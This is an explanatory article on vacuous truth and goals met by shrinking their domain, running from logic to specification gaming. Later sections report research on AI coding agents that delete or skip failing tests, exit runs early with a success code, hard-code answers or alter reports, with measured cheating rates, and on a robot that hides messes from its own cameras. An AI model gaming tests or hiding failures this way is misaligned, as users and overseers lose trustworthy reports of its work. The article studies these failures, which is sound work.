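# Vacuous truth and goals satisfied by shrinking their domain

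## Why a statement about every member of an empty set is true

In modern logic, a statement about every member of a set is true if the set has no members, and a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true if A never holds. Such statements are called vacuous truths. For example, if a room has no phones in it, "all phones in the room are switched off" is true, and so is "all phones in the room are switched on".

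Goals such as "everyone is fed" and "all tests pass" also require every member of a set to have some property, and each becomes true when the set is empty, whatever happened to the people or the tests. Someone who pursues such a goal can therefore reach it either by improving the members that fall short or by getting rid of them. This problem arises from a convention about the word "every", and it occurs in software testing, the mathematical checking of hardware and programs, social statistics and moral philosophy.

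### The universal quantifier and its domain

Logicians write "for every x" as ∀x and call the symbol ∀ the universal quantifier. A statement such as "every phone in the room is off" combines it with a set D, here the phones in the room, and a property P, here being off. D is the domain of the statement. In symbols:

∀x (D(x) → P(x))

The formula means that, for any x, if x is in D, then x has P. Textbook logic usually assumes that there is at least one thing x can refer to, but not that D has any members. The arrow stands for the material conditional, which is false only when the "if" part, or antecedent, is true and the "then" part is false. In a room without phones, the antecedent is false for everything, including the lamp and the chairs, so the conditional is true for everything and the whole statement is true.

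Ordinary arithmetic depends on this definition of "if". For example, every integer greater than 5 is greater than 3. In other words, for every integer x, if x > 5, then x > 3. When x = 2, this becomes "if 2 > 5, then 2 > 3". Both halves are false, but the whole statement must be true for the general claim to hold, so accepting the general claim means accepting a vacuous truth.

The same statement has an equivalent form that many people find easier to believe:

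¬∃x (D(x) ∧ ¬P(x))

The statement "every member of the set D has the property P" is true if no member of D lacks P, that is, if the statement has no counterexample. A counterexample to "every phone in the room is off" would be a phone in the room that is on, and a room without phones has none. It has no phone that is off either, so "every phone in the room is on" is also true. The two statements do not contradict each other, but together they imply that the room has no phones, since any phone would have to be on and off at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* gives a parallel example from contemporary logic, in which "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" are both true.

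Removing a member from D can remove a counterexample but cannot create one, provided the remaining members don't change. A true universal statement about D therefore stays true as D shrinks, and a false one becomes true once every counterexample is removed. Emptying D makes "every member of D has P" true for any property P, even one that no member ever had.

### Empty "and", empty "or"

Over a finite domain, a universal statement amounts to a long "and": this phone is off, and that phone is off, and so on to the end of the list. The programming language Python has a function for this, all(), which takes a list of truth values and returns True if none of them is false. Its partner any() does the same for "or". The value of all([]), an "and" with nothing in it, follows from how lists split. Cut a list L into two parts, and all(L) must equal all(first part) and all(second part). Now let the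 first part be the whole of L and the second part be empty:

all(L) = all(L) and all([])

Let L be a list with the single entry True. Then `all(L + [])` is True, and since it equals `all(L) and all([])`, `all([])` must also be True. The parallel argument for "or" uses a list with the single entry False and shows that `any([])` must be False. Similarly, the sum of no numbers is 0 and the product of no numbers is 1, because adding 0 or multiplying by 1 leaves a number unchanged.

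Python's all() returns True for an empty list, and the equivalent functions in JavaScript, Rust, Kotlin, C# and C++ do the same. It works like a loop that starts from True and switches to False at the first failing item, so with no items it stays True. In *any(), all() and empty iterable*, a thread on the Python mailing list, Chase (2009) objected that the documentation was misleading because an empty list has no true item, yet the function returns True. Paul Rubin replied that "all the items are true" means the same as "no items are false", and an empty list has no false items. Rubin was right about the logic, but Chase had read the English sentence the way most people do, and Python's built-in help now explains what happens when there are no items.

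### Why logicians keep the convention

The splitting argument is one reason for the convention. Another is that it keeps negation simple, because "every D is P" is false exactly when some D is not P, with no special case for when there are no Ds. Mathematicians also rely on it in proofs by induction, where the base case often involves an empty set.

Treating statements about empty sets as true is also practical, because people often want to generalise before they know whether a set has any members, and sometimes they hope it has none. Pima Open's *Module 3*, a chapter of a logic textbook, gives the example of a rule about deserters, which doesn't commit anyone to the existence of deserters and is meant to prevent there being any. An empty domain is a success for that rule but a catastrophe for "everyone is fed". The two have the same logical form, so whether an empty domain is good or bad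 depends on what the author of the rule cares about.

Logicians know that the convention sits badly with English. According to *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most English speakers take "every S is P" to require that there be some S, and every modern logic textbook has to deal with the apparent implausibility. The common defence is that the notation serves the purposes of logic and was never meant to capture each nuance of the English. Anyone who wants the stronger claim can write it, by adding a clause:

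∀x (S(x) → P(x)) ∧ ∃x S(x)

A writer who wants to require that some S exists can write "every S is P, and there is at least one S." This is a reasonable defence of the notation, but it relies on the writer to notice when the second clause is missing. The clause also rules out only the completely empty case, since a single remaining S satisfies it.

### Existential import and presupposition

The added clause restores existential import, which older logic had built in. A statement has existential import if it can be true only when its subject exists. In the logic that descends from Aristotle, "every S is P" implies "some S is P", and that inference is valid only if "every S is P" is false when there are no S. On this reading, "all phones in the room are switched off" is false in the empty room.

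Requiring affirmative statements to have existing subjects also creates problems, which medieval logicians worked through. Under that requirement, "a rose is a flower" is false in a winter without roses. John Buridan, in the fourteenth century, avoided this problem by enlarging the domain. He held that in a scientific claim the word "human" covers all past, present and future humans, and even possible ones, so the subject is not empty.

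Scholars dispute whether Aristotle held the doctrine. Yi (2025) argues in *Did Aristotle have a Doctrine of Existential Import?* that he did not. The evidence includes a passage in the *Prior Analytics* where Aristotle treats it as provable that the goat-stag, an imaginary animal, is an object of knowledge as something that does not exist. If "every" implies "some", it follows that some goat-stag is an object of knowledge, even though there are no goat-stags. Yi concludes that for Aristotle neither form of statement required existence. This dispute is about who held the doctrine, which is clear enough as a possible meaning of "every".

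The philosopher Peter Strawson proposed instead in 1952 that if John has no children, "all John's children are asleep" is neither true nor false, because the question of its truth does not arise. The sentence presupposes that John has children. *Presupposition* (2011), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that one sentence presupposes another if, whenever the first is true or false, the second is true. "I have written to every headmaster in Rochdale" presupposes that Rochdale has headmasters. Presuppositions also remain in contexts where ordinary implications do not, such as questions. "Have you written to every headmaster in Rochdale?" does not imply that anyone wrote a letter, but it still presupposes that Rochdale has headmasters. Robert Stalnaker later applied the idea to people instead of sentences. On Stalnaker's account, a presupposition is what a speaker would normally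 expect the participants in a conversation to share as background.

| Reading of "every D is P" | True when | If D is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Modern logic | D is a subset of P | True |
| Existential import | D is a subset of P, and D has a member | False |
| Presupposition (Strawson) | D is a subset of P, and D has a member | Neither true nor false |

Strawson's version is closest to how people talk, but it is awkward to calculate with. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* reproduces an objection that Timothy Smiley published in 1967. Start from a truth: no man is a chimera. Strawson's rules then license these steps, one after another:

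1. No chimera is a man.
2. Every chimera is a non-man.
3. Some chimera is a non-man.
4. Some non-man is a chimera.

The last line is false, since there are non-men but no chimeras. Each step passes Strawson's test, which requires only that a step never lead directly from a truth to a falsehood. Because lines 1 to 3 have no truth value, the argument can reach a falsehood without failing the test at any step. A person who reasons in two or three steps may never run into this problem, but a program that chains thousands of steps needs rules that stay safe however long the chain becomes, and the modern convention provides them.

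### How people answer when the set is empty

Experiments support the suspicion that ordinary speakers do not follow the convention. In *Neglect-Zero Effects in the Interpretation of Quantifiers and Disjunction*, Bott, Schlotterbeck and colleagues showed German speakers a question such as "Is every square blue?", followed by a picture, and let them answer "yes", "no" or "odd question". When the picture contained no squares, about 90% of the answers were "odd question", and the rate was similar when the question used "no", "more than three" or "fewer than three" instead of "every". These were also the fastest answers in the experiment, which fits the idea that people check whether there are any squares before they look at colours. When the question was "Is every triangle either red or blue?" and there were no triangles, 632 of 710 answers were "odd question" and 56 were "yes", the correct answer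 in modern logic.

An earlier survey asked English speakers to judge statements rather than answer questions. They could mark sentences such as "Every American king lives in New York" as "true", "false" or "can't say". About two thirds of the answers to such sentences were "false", and nearly all the rest were "can't say". That looks more like existential import than presupposition. Bott and colleagues object that "can't say" may suggest ignorance more than oddness, and people know that the United States has no king. Linguists still disagree about where the oddness comes from, and Ramotowska's *When Nothing Matters* sets out competing accounts. This disagreement matters little for the reading of goals, because on either result very few people answer "true", as a formal checker would.

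However, speakers are not entirely consistent. A lecturer who reports having answered every question in every class has not lied if one class asked no questions. Participants in these experiments also knew, from the picture or from general knowledge, that the set was empty. Someone who hears that all tests passed usually has no such information and naturally assumes that there were tests. If there were none, the report is true but gives the listener a false belief.

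A formal checker, a program that works out whether a formula holds, does not assume that a set has members unless someone writes that into the formula. It looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, the formula passes. The person who set the goal "everyone is fed" took the existence of the people for granted and so had no reason to mention it.

### Specifications and specification gaming

A specification is a precise statement, often in a formal language, of what a system must do. An optimiser is any process that searches possible actions or designs for one that does well by a stated measure. Machine-learning algorithms and managers with quarterly targets are both optimisers. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

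Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A person asked to stack blocks would never think to state these conditions, much as nobody adds "and there are people" to "everyone is fed". Krakovna and colleagues observe that such assumptions often never occurred to the designer, and that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

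Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally define a related term, reward hacking, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy, the reward that the system optimises, with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. A proxy fails this standard if even one available course of action raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

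Programmers often write a specification as a precondition on a program's input and a postcondition on its output. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition might be that the list contains at least one number, and the postcondition that the result is in the list and no number in the list exceeds it. Together they form a conditional requirement that if the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition must hold at the end. Given an empty list, the program may return anything without violating its specification, which is reasonable because an empty list has no largest number. But if someone mistakenly requires a list whose length is both greater than 5 and less than 3, no input meets the precondition, so every program satisfies the specification, including one that always returns 7. Hardware engineers call the corresponding fault antecedent failure.

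## How removing members can satisfy a goal more cheaply than helping them

A requirement is vacuously true if no input can meet its precondition, which is usually a mistake. A universal goal can also become vacuous because whoever pursues it can change what it covers. A charity that wants everyone on its food register to be fed can either hand out food or remove hungry people from the register.

### A domain that the agent can change

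To describe this, the goal has to mention the state of the world, s:

for all x in D(s), P(x, s)

D(s) is the set of things the goal covers when the world is in state s, and P(x, s) means that x has the required property in that state. For the charity, D(s) is the set of people on the register, and P(x, s) means that person x is fed. An agent's actions change s, and so they can change D as well as P. Giving someone a meal changes P for that person, while crossing out the name changes D. Either action is enough, because the goal requires only this of each person x:

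x is not in D(s), or P(x, s)

The conditional "if x is on the register, x is fed" is equivalent to "x is not on the register, or x is fed". A planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal, treats both ways of satisfying the "or" as equally good unless its designer gives it a basis for ranking them.

Many planners avoid the problem by assuming that objects never appear or disappear. Penberthy and Weld's *UCPOP* describes a planner that accepts universal goals and expands each one into a list of conditions, one for each object. If the world contains two blocks, A and B, "every block is on something" becomes "A is on something, and B is on something". No action can create or delete a block, so the planner cannot meet the goal by getting rid of B.

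*Planning with Dynamically Changing Domains* (Soutchanski and Liu, 2025) drops this assumption because in some practical problems the set of objects changes as the plan proceeds. Its example is based on the television game Countdown, where a player combines six numbers to reach a target and cannot use any number twice. Using up numbers does no harm there because the goal is existential. Some number must equal the target, so an empty set cannot satisfy the goal.

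Even when the set of objects is fixed, an agent can also satisfy a goal by removing members if an action can change which objects the goal covers. When the charity crosses names off the food register, those people still exist, but the goal no longer covers them.

Removal works because a universal goal that holds for a set also holds for every subset. *Monotonicity and reasoning with determiners* proves this by counting exceptions. If no member of the larger set lacks the property, no member of the smaller set does. The proof assumes that removal doesn't change the remaining members, but if the people the charity crossed out had been cooking for their neighbours, those neighbours might go hungry.

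### What it costs to feed people or strike them off

Suppose the register lists 100 people, of whom 20 are hungry. Feeding a person costs 5 units and striking a person off costs 1. The charity can make "everyone on the register is fed" true by feeding the 20 hungry people, for 100 units, or by striking them off, for 20. An agent that minimizes the cost of meeting the goal will strike them off.

The agent can make this choice separately for each person. If one of the 20 lives next door and takes only half a unit to feed, the plan that uses the fewest units is to feed that person and strike off the other 19. The agent helps people who are easy to help and removes the rest, so a visitor who saw the neighbour being fed might think the scheme was working.

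Striking off all 100 people also makes the goal true, but it takes 100 units, as much as feeding the hungry. An agent that knows who is hungry gains nothing by removing the other 80. But if the agent doesn't know, and checking each person takes 2 units, then checking everyone and striking off the hungry takes 220 units, while checking everyone and feeding the hungry takes 300. Striking everyone off unchecked still takes 100. Deleting the whole register with a single command might take less than any of these.

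Database researchers study a similar choice in repairing tables whose records contradict each other. Under a typical rule, any two records with the same zip code must have the same city. *Computing Optimal Repairs for Functional Dependencies* (2017) defines two ways to make a table obey such rules, by deleting records or by changing the values in them. In each case, the best repair makes the smallest change. An empty table would obey every such rule, but requiring the fewest deletions normally rules it out.

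Another advantage of deletion is that it invents no data. If nobody knows the right city, deleting the record may be more honest than guessing, because a changed value may produce a record that describes nobody. Deletion is also better understood. *Optimal Repairs for Unary Functional Dependencies* (2026) explains that theorists can tell, for every set of these rules, whether an efficient method exists for finding the fewest deletions, but they have only partial results for changing values.

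Deletion can change whom the data describe. *The Cost of Representation by Subset Repairs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test on a table built from a US census survey, in which 20% of the people had a disability and their records were four times as noisy as the others. The smallest set of deletions that made the table consistent left 64.25% of the records, but the share of people with disabilities fell to 9%. A faster, approximate method removed everyone with a disability. The researchers chose the level of noise, so these figures don't measure a fault in the census itself.

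Liu and colleagues then required that people with disabilities make up 20% of the repaired table. The best repair now kept only 34.25% of the original records. It restored the 20% share almost entirely by deleting other people's records. For every 100 original records, it kept about 27 for everyone else, down from about 58 before the requirement, and about 6.9 for people with disabilities, up from about 5.8.

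### How shares, averages and counts respond

Removing people can also help when the goal is to raise a share rather than to reach everyone. If the charity feeds ten hungry people, the share of people on the register who are fed rises from 80% to 90%. If it strikes ten hungry people off instead, 80 of the remaining 90 are fed, or 88.9%, which is nearly as high and costs 10 units instead of 50. If the charity strikes everyone off, the universal goal is true, but the share is undefined because it is 0 divided by 0.

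Removing hungry people from the count becomes a better substitute for feeding them as a programme approaches its target. If k of n people are fed, feeding one more raises the share fed by 1/n. Removing one hungry person raises it by k/(n(n − 1)), which is k/(n − 1) times as much. When nobody is fed, removing one person leaves the share at zero. With 80 fed out of 100, removal produces 80/99, or about 81%, of the gain from feeding, at a fifth of the cost. When only one hungry person is left, either feeding or removing that person brings the share to 100%.

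According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers*, "all" is decreasing in its first argument, which means that a true "all" sentence stays true when the set named by the noun shrinks. "Most" and "at least two-thirds of the" are neither increasing nor decreasing in that position. For example, if most children are asleep, it doesn't follow that most tall children are. So if a goal is stated as a share, the agent has to choose the right members to remove.

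The same is true of an average. Suppose n people have an average of m, and the agent removes someone whose value is x. The old total was nm, so the new average is (nm − x)/(n − 1), provided that someone is left. Subtracting the old average gives the change:

(nm − x)/(n − 1) − m = (m − x)/(n − 1)

In a group of n members with average m, removing a member with value x raises the average exactly when x is less than m. Adding a member with value x changes the average by (x − m)/(n + 1), which is positive exactly when x is greater than m.

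A goal of raising the average can also give an agent a reason to keep removing people after the hungry are gone. Suppose the 20 hungry people eat one meal a day, 70 others eat three and the remaining ten eat four. The average is 2.7 meals. Removing the hungry from the register raises it to 3.125, which puts the 70 people who eat three meals below average. Removing them too raises it to 4, with ten people left on the register. The universal goal gives no reason to remove these 70 people, since it is already satisfied once the hungry are gone.

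Pei, Han and Lakshmanan, in *Mining Frequent Itemsets with Convertible Constraints*, classify such conditions to help programs search through large collections of sets. A condition is anti-monotone if, whenever a set violates it, so does every larger set that contains it. Removing members from a set that meets an anti-monotone condition therefore never violates the condition. A condition is monotone if, whenever a set meets it, so does every larger set that contains it. A minimum average is neither. In one of their examples, the average must be at least 25. Items worth 10 and 30 fail, with an average of 20, but adding an item worth 40 raises the average to about 26.7. Removing the item worth 10 instead would raise it to 30.

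Pei and colleagues found a way to make averages easier to search. If the program lists the items from the highest value to the lowest, removing items from the end of the list never lowers the average. This shortcut is harmless when the items are goods in a shop, but an agent trying to raise the average on the food register could use the same ordering to decide which person to remove next.

The table shows how each measure changes when one person leaves or joins the original register. A "fed" person here is someone who eats three meals a day.

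| Measure and starting value | Remove a hungry person | Remove a fed person | Add a hungry person | Add a fed person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is fed: false | True once the last one goes | False | False | False |
| Number hungry: 20 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Share fed: 80% | 80.8% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Average meals: 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.70 (slightly lower) | 2.68 | 2.70 (slightly higher) |
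| Fewest meals anyone eats: 1 | 3 once the last one goes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number fed: 80 | 80 | 79 | 80 | 81 |

The number of people fed is the only measure in the table that never improves when someone leaves, but the charity can raise it by enrolling people who already eat well. If the score is the number fed minus the number hungry, removing a hungry person again gains more per unit than feeding one. That score starts at 60, and feeding a hungry person adds 2 points for 5 units, while removing one adds 1 point for 1 unit.

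A goal based on the minimum focuses on the worst-off person, and in one setting this does protect people. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models a service whose users are more likely to leave when it serves them badly. In a simulation with three groups of users, one group dominated the others in every stable outcome when the system minimised average error. A system that limited the worst error for any group was stable. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that a standard fairness rule applied at each step can still increase the imbalance if it equalises something other than what drives people away.

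In these models, users leave because of bad service, and the system has no separate way to remove them. Improving service for the worst-off group therefore keeps that group in the domain. But an agent that can remove people directly can raise the minimum by removing whoever has the least.

### Different ways to make a domain smaller

The charity could reclassify hungry people by striking their names off the register or moving them to a separate list of "pending cases". It could also prevent new entries by closing applications, or leave the register alone and hide people from the measurement by skipping certain streets when it counts the hungry. At the extreme, an agent could remove people from the domain by killing them. Redefining "fed" to include anyone who has eaten a biscuit is different, because it changes the property rather than the domain.

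These methods leave different evidence. An auditor with last month's register can find the names that are now missing and ask what happened to those people, but the register won't include anyone the charity never allowed to apply. The auditor can detect skipped streets only by comparing the count with the full register.

England's waiting list for planned hospital care shows several of these effects in a real register, mixed with legitimate removals. The list counts "pathways", each running from a referral to the start of treatment or another recorded end. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, found that in May 2025 hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals. The list should have grown, yet it fell by 29,814 from the month before. The difference came from what officials call unreported removals:

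unreported removals = old list + new referrals − completed pathways − new list

Unreported removals averaged 244,578 a month over two years, or about 3% of the waiting list. Some resulted from reclassification. In early 2024 the official figures stopped including waiting lists for community services, which accounted for about 36,000 unreported removals in February alone. Other patients may have been missing from the count altogether. One booking system automatically drops referrals after 180 days without action, and hospitals do not always report those referrals in the national figures.

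Fewer people may also join the list. The health department told HSJ, a British health-service journal, that it was helping family doctors seek specialist advice before making referrals. This spares patients a pointless wait if the advice solves their problem, but if they still need hospital care, the list does not record that need.

People disagree about whether these removals amount to manipulation. Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* reports a claim by The Times that the list fell by 86,000 only because patients were removed through "validation", the checking of records for errors and changed needs. The health department replied that the claim "is not true".

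NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) gives some support to the department. Unreported removals are not new, as they made up 17% of all removals before the pandemic and 14% since 2021. Among the cases from 2025 with a recorded reason, 49% of patients had started treatment, almost the same proportion as among reported completions. Another 11% had missed their first appointment, compared with 1% of reported completions. But only 113,000 cases had a recorded reason. The health minister Karin Smyth put the total for the 2025/26 financial year at 3.18 million in the parliamentary answer *NHS* (2026), so the known reasons cover only a few per cent of the removals. If the recorded cases are typical, it is unlikely that most removals were improper, but these figures cannot show how many patients left the list while still needing care.

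An agent that is prevented from removing members of a domain in one way may find another. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern in AI systems that search for ways to reach a goal, where the search may find a similar method after a designer blocks the first. If the charity forbids its agent to strike people off, but moving someone to the list of pending cases costs 2 units, the agent will move people there. Feeding someone costs least only when every alternative costs more than 5 units.

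### When an empty set is the aim

Some goals require a set to be empty. A programmer whose goal is "no errors remain" wants to empty the set of errors, and leaving a few to keep the statement from being vacuous would defeat the purpose. Suppose a program has 50 functions, the separate pieces of code that do its work, and three of them contain errors. The programmer can remove every error by correcting the three functions, which leaves 50 working functions, by deleting them, which leaves 47, or by deleting the whole program, which leaves none.

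A universal goal is met when no member of D lacks P. A member that lacks P can stop being a failure by gaining P or by leaving D. Removing some or all members of D is a problem when they were worth keeping. But if nothing uses one of the three faulty functions, deleting it may be better than repairing it.

A register also needs some removals to stay accurate. Watson and Fisher note that the hospital waiting list should no longer include duplicates or people who have had private treatment or left the country. If five of the 20 hungry entries on the food register are duplicates, deleting them raises the share fed to 80 out of 95, or 84.2%. Deleting five hungry people gives the same figure. Even the hospital list's reported completions are ambiguous in a similar way, because a pathway counts as completed when a patient starts treatment or dies before treatment. An observer needs to know why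 each member left to tell a good removal from a bad one.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, give an example in which the right answer depends on what happened before the removal. A user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents. Deleting files is a reasonable way to free space, and it would have done little harm if the agent had copied the documents to tape first. Weld and Etzioni therefore propose a rule that the agent must not make this statement false of any file f:

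f is on tape, or f still exists

In the food register example, leaving the domain was one way to satisfy the "or" condition. Here, deleting a file breaks the rule unless a copy is already on tape. An agent must therefore archive a file before deleting it, and it should refuse the request if it cannot free the space without destroying valuable files.

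## Programs that return nothing and coding agents that remove tests

Real programs have reached their goals in much the same way as the imaginary agent that freed disk space by deleting irreplaceable documents. An early example is GenProg, a program from 2009 that repairs other programs by simulated evolution. A user gives it a faulty program and a set of tests. GenProg makes many altered versions of the program, mainly by deleting, copying and reordering pieces of its code, and runs the tests on each version. Versions that pass more tests produce more offspring, and the search ends when one passes every test.

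### An empty list is never out of order

MIT Lincoln Laboratory once tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, reported in a 2013 talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, that the tests checked whether the output was sorted. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand accounts, that the tests scored an empty list as not being out of order.

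That score was logically correct. A list y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is in ascending order if:

for all i from 1 to n − 1, yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁

An empty list has no neighbouring pairs, so no pair is out of order. The same is true of a list with one item, so a program that returned only the first number it received would have passed too.

The tests never compared the output with the input. Requiring both to have the same length would rule out the empty list, but a program could still return [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 2]. The full requirement is that the output is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input does, so an empty output is correct only for an empty input. Weimer notes that more tests gave a better repair. The weakness is not limited to evolved programs, since a language model has also satisfied a proof checker by returning an empty list.

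GenProg left the tests unchanged here, and they all ran and passed. Each test checked the order of the items in the output, and GenProg's edit shrank that set of items. An edit that makes a program return early is much smaller than one that corrects a faulty sorting method, so a search that tries small random edits may well find it first.

### Deleted features and missing answers

Weimer describes a similar repair to a small web server called nullhttpd. An attacker could take control of the server through a flaw in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. GenProg's five tests of normal behaviour included requests such as fetching a page, but no legitimate POST request. GenProg removed the POST feature. No POST request could then take over the server, because the server no longer handled any. With a sixth test, GenProg found a high-quality repair.

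In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. One evolved program deleted the answer file and output nothing. According to Lehman and colleagues, the scoring function then found no differences and gave perfect marks to that program and all the other candidates, many of which were broken. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used almost none.

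These failures led Weimer to recommend asking of any test whether it could be passed by an empty program, or by one that crashes or loops forever. An empty program would pass a test that checks only that a certain bad phrase is absent from the output, because it outputs nothing.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches that researchers had reported for GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches did not produce correct outputs even for the tests, which went unnoticed because the evaluation software had errors. The overwhelming majority were wrong, and each of these was equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality. Some introduced new security holes. The study shows that these systems often deleted code, but not how often the deletion made a requirement vacuous by emptying its domain, since a patch can also delete a safety check and let more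 bad inputs through.

GenProg's creators, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, reply in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025) that deletion is sometimes acceptable. They recall an experiment with a web server whose text-replacement function had a security hole. One repair closed the hole but also stopped the function from replacing single characters. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past requests, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. They argue that such a repair may be reasonable when the hole is severe and nobody is available to fix it properly. This assumes that future users will want the same things as past ones, which is more likely for an obscure option than for the whole POST feature.

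### Agents that stop looking or stop playing

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a well-known thought experiment in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes. If the reward depends on what the robot's own cameras detect, the robot might switch off its vision or cover the messes with something opaque. The goal "every mess the robot sees gets cleaned up" then holds because the robot sees none. The robot has hidden members of the domain from the measurement, as a charity would if it skipped certain streets when counting the hungry.

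An agent can also avoid failure by stopping the activity in which it might fail. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy published a program that learned to play Nintendo games. It analyzed a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the game's memory that tended to rise, then searched for button presses that raised them. In Tetris, where the player loses when the blocks reach the top, the program paused the game just before losing and left it paused, so it never lost that game. The program chose its moves by search, not by reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions.

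Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved neural network that won matches of five-in-a-row by crashing its opponents. In 1997, students at the University of Texas wrote programs to play the game on an unlimited board for a class competition. The network began with a move extremely far away. Opposing programs expanded their stored board to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

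Reinforcement learning can favour this behaviour because the agent's total score is the sum of its rewards from each step until the episode, one run of the task, ends. Suppose a robot faces ten messes, clears one per step, and loses a point after each step for every mess that remains. It loses 9 + 8 + … + 1 + 0 = 45 points by cleaning the room. If it can end the episode at the start by switching itself off, its score is a sum of no numbers, which is 0, so switching off immediately is the best available plan. The designer could penalise the robot for switching off early, but the penalty would have to exceed 45 points, and it would have to rise with the number of messes.

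### How a coding agent can run fewer tests

Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run commands, and both their developers and their users often judge them by whether all tests pass. In practice this goal covers only the tests that produce a result. If R(s) is the set of those tests when the project's files are in state s, the goal is:

for all t in R(s), t passes

An agent can shrink R(s) by deleting a failing test or by adding the skip marker that programmers use for tests that don't apply on a particular machine. It can also end the test run early. A test runner, the program that finds and runs the tests, often loads the agent's code into its own process. If that code stops the process with exit status 0, the conventional signal for success, the remaining tests never run, and a grader that checks only the exit status records a pass.

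In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) describe a reasoning model that OpenAI was training to write code. The model learned to exit before all the tests had run, and to raise the error that makes the test runner skip a test.

Other forms of cheating do not change R(s). For example, an agent may hard-code answers by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem.

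| What the agent does | Tests that give a result | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a failing test | Fewer | The domain |
| Marks a failing test as skipped | Fewer | The domain |
| Ends the run early | Fewer, or none | The domain |
| Edits the expected answer | The same | The standard for passing |
| Hard-codes the answers | The same | The program's output on known inputs |
| Returns an object that claims to equal everything | The same | The comparison |
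| Alters the report so that failures appear as passes | The same | The record of the result |

Whether an edit shrinks the domain can depend on whether one counts tests or the checks inside them, called assertions. A test often contains several assertions and passes if all of them hold. Deleting one assertion leaves the number of tests unchanged but reduces the number of assertions. Changing an assertion to check for the opposite result reduces neither number.

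### What the cheating rates include

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating with tasks that agents could not pass honestly. It used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and 103 harder puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Each task had two impossible versions. One changed a single expected answer to a wrong one, and the other added a check that contradicted an existing check. The instructions told agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a flawed test, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions.

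The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one wrong answer, but 2.9% of the same kind of task in LiveCodeBench. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%.

These rates combine every kind of cheating. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to sort the successful cheats on the contradictory tasks into four types: modifying the tests, making comparisons always succeed, giving different answers on successive calls, and recognising particular tests. Modifying the tests made up more than 79% of the cheats by the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix, and each type made up more than 14% of their cheats.

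Even the figure for modified tests counts edits as well as removals. Deleting either of two contradictory checks would make the task possible, but so would changing one to match the other. In one example from the paper, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a check so that it required two things to be the same instead of different, which left the check in the domain. The paper opens with a case of removal, in which a user complained that a coding assistant had "casually deleted" a test file, but this anecdote is not part of the measured rates.

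Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured deletions separately in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which had honest solutions. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, the visible test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit or delete any of these. The researchers withheld up to ten more test cases per problem. They looked for cheating using these hidden cases, a check for changes to the test files, and language-model judges, then reviewed suspicious runs by hand.

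The table gives their results for three commercial agents on the 145 problems with clear and consistent tests.

| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Modified a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Wrote a partial solution that worked on many cases | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

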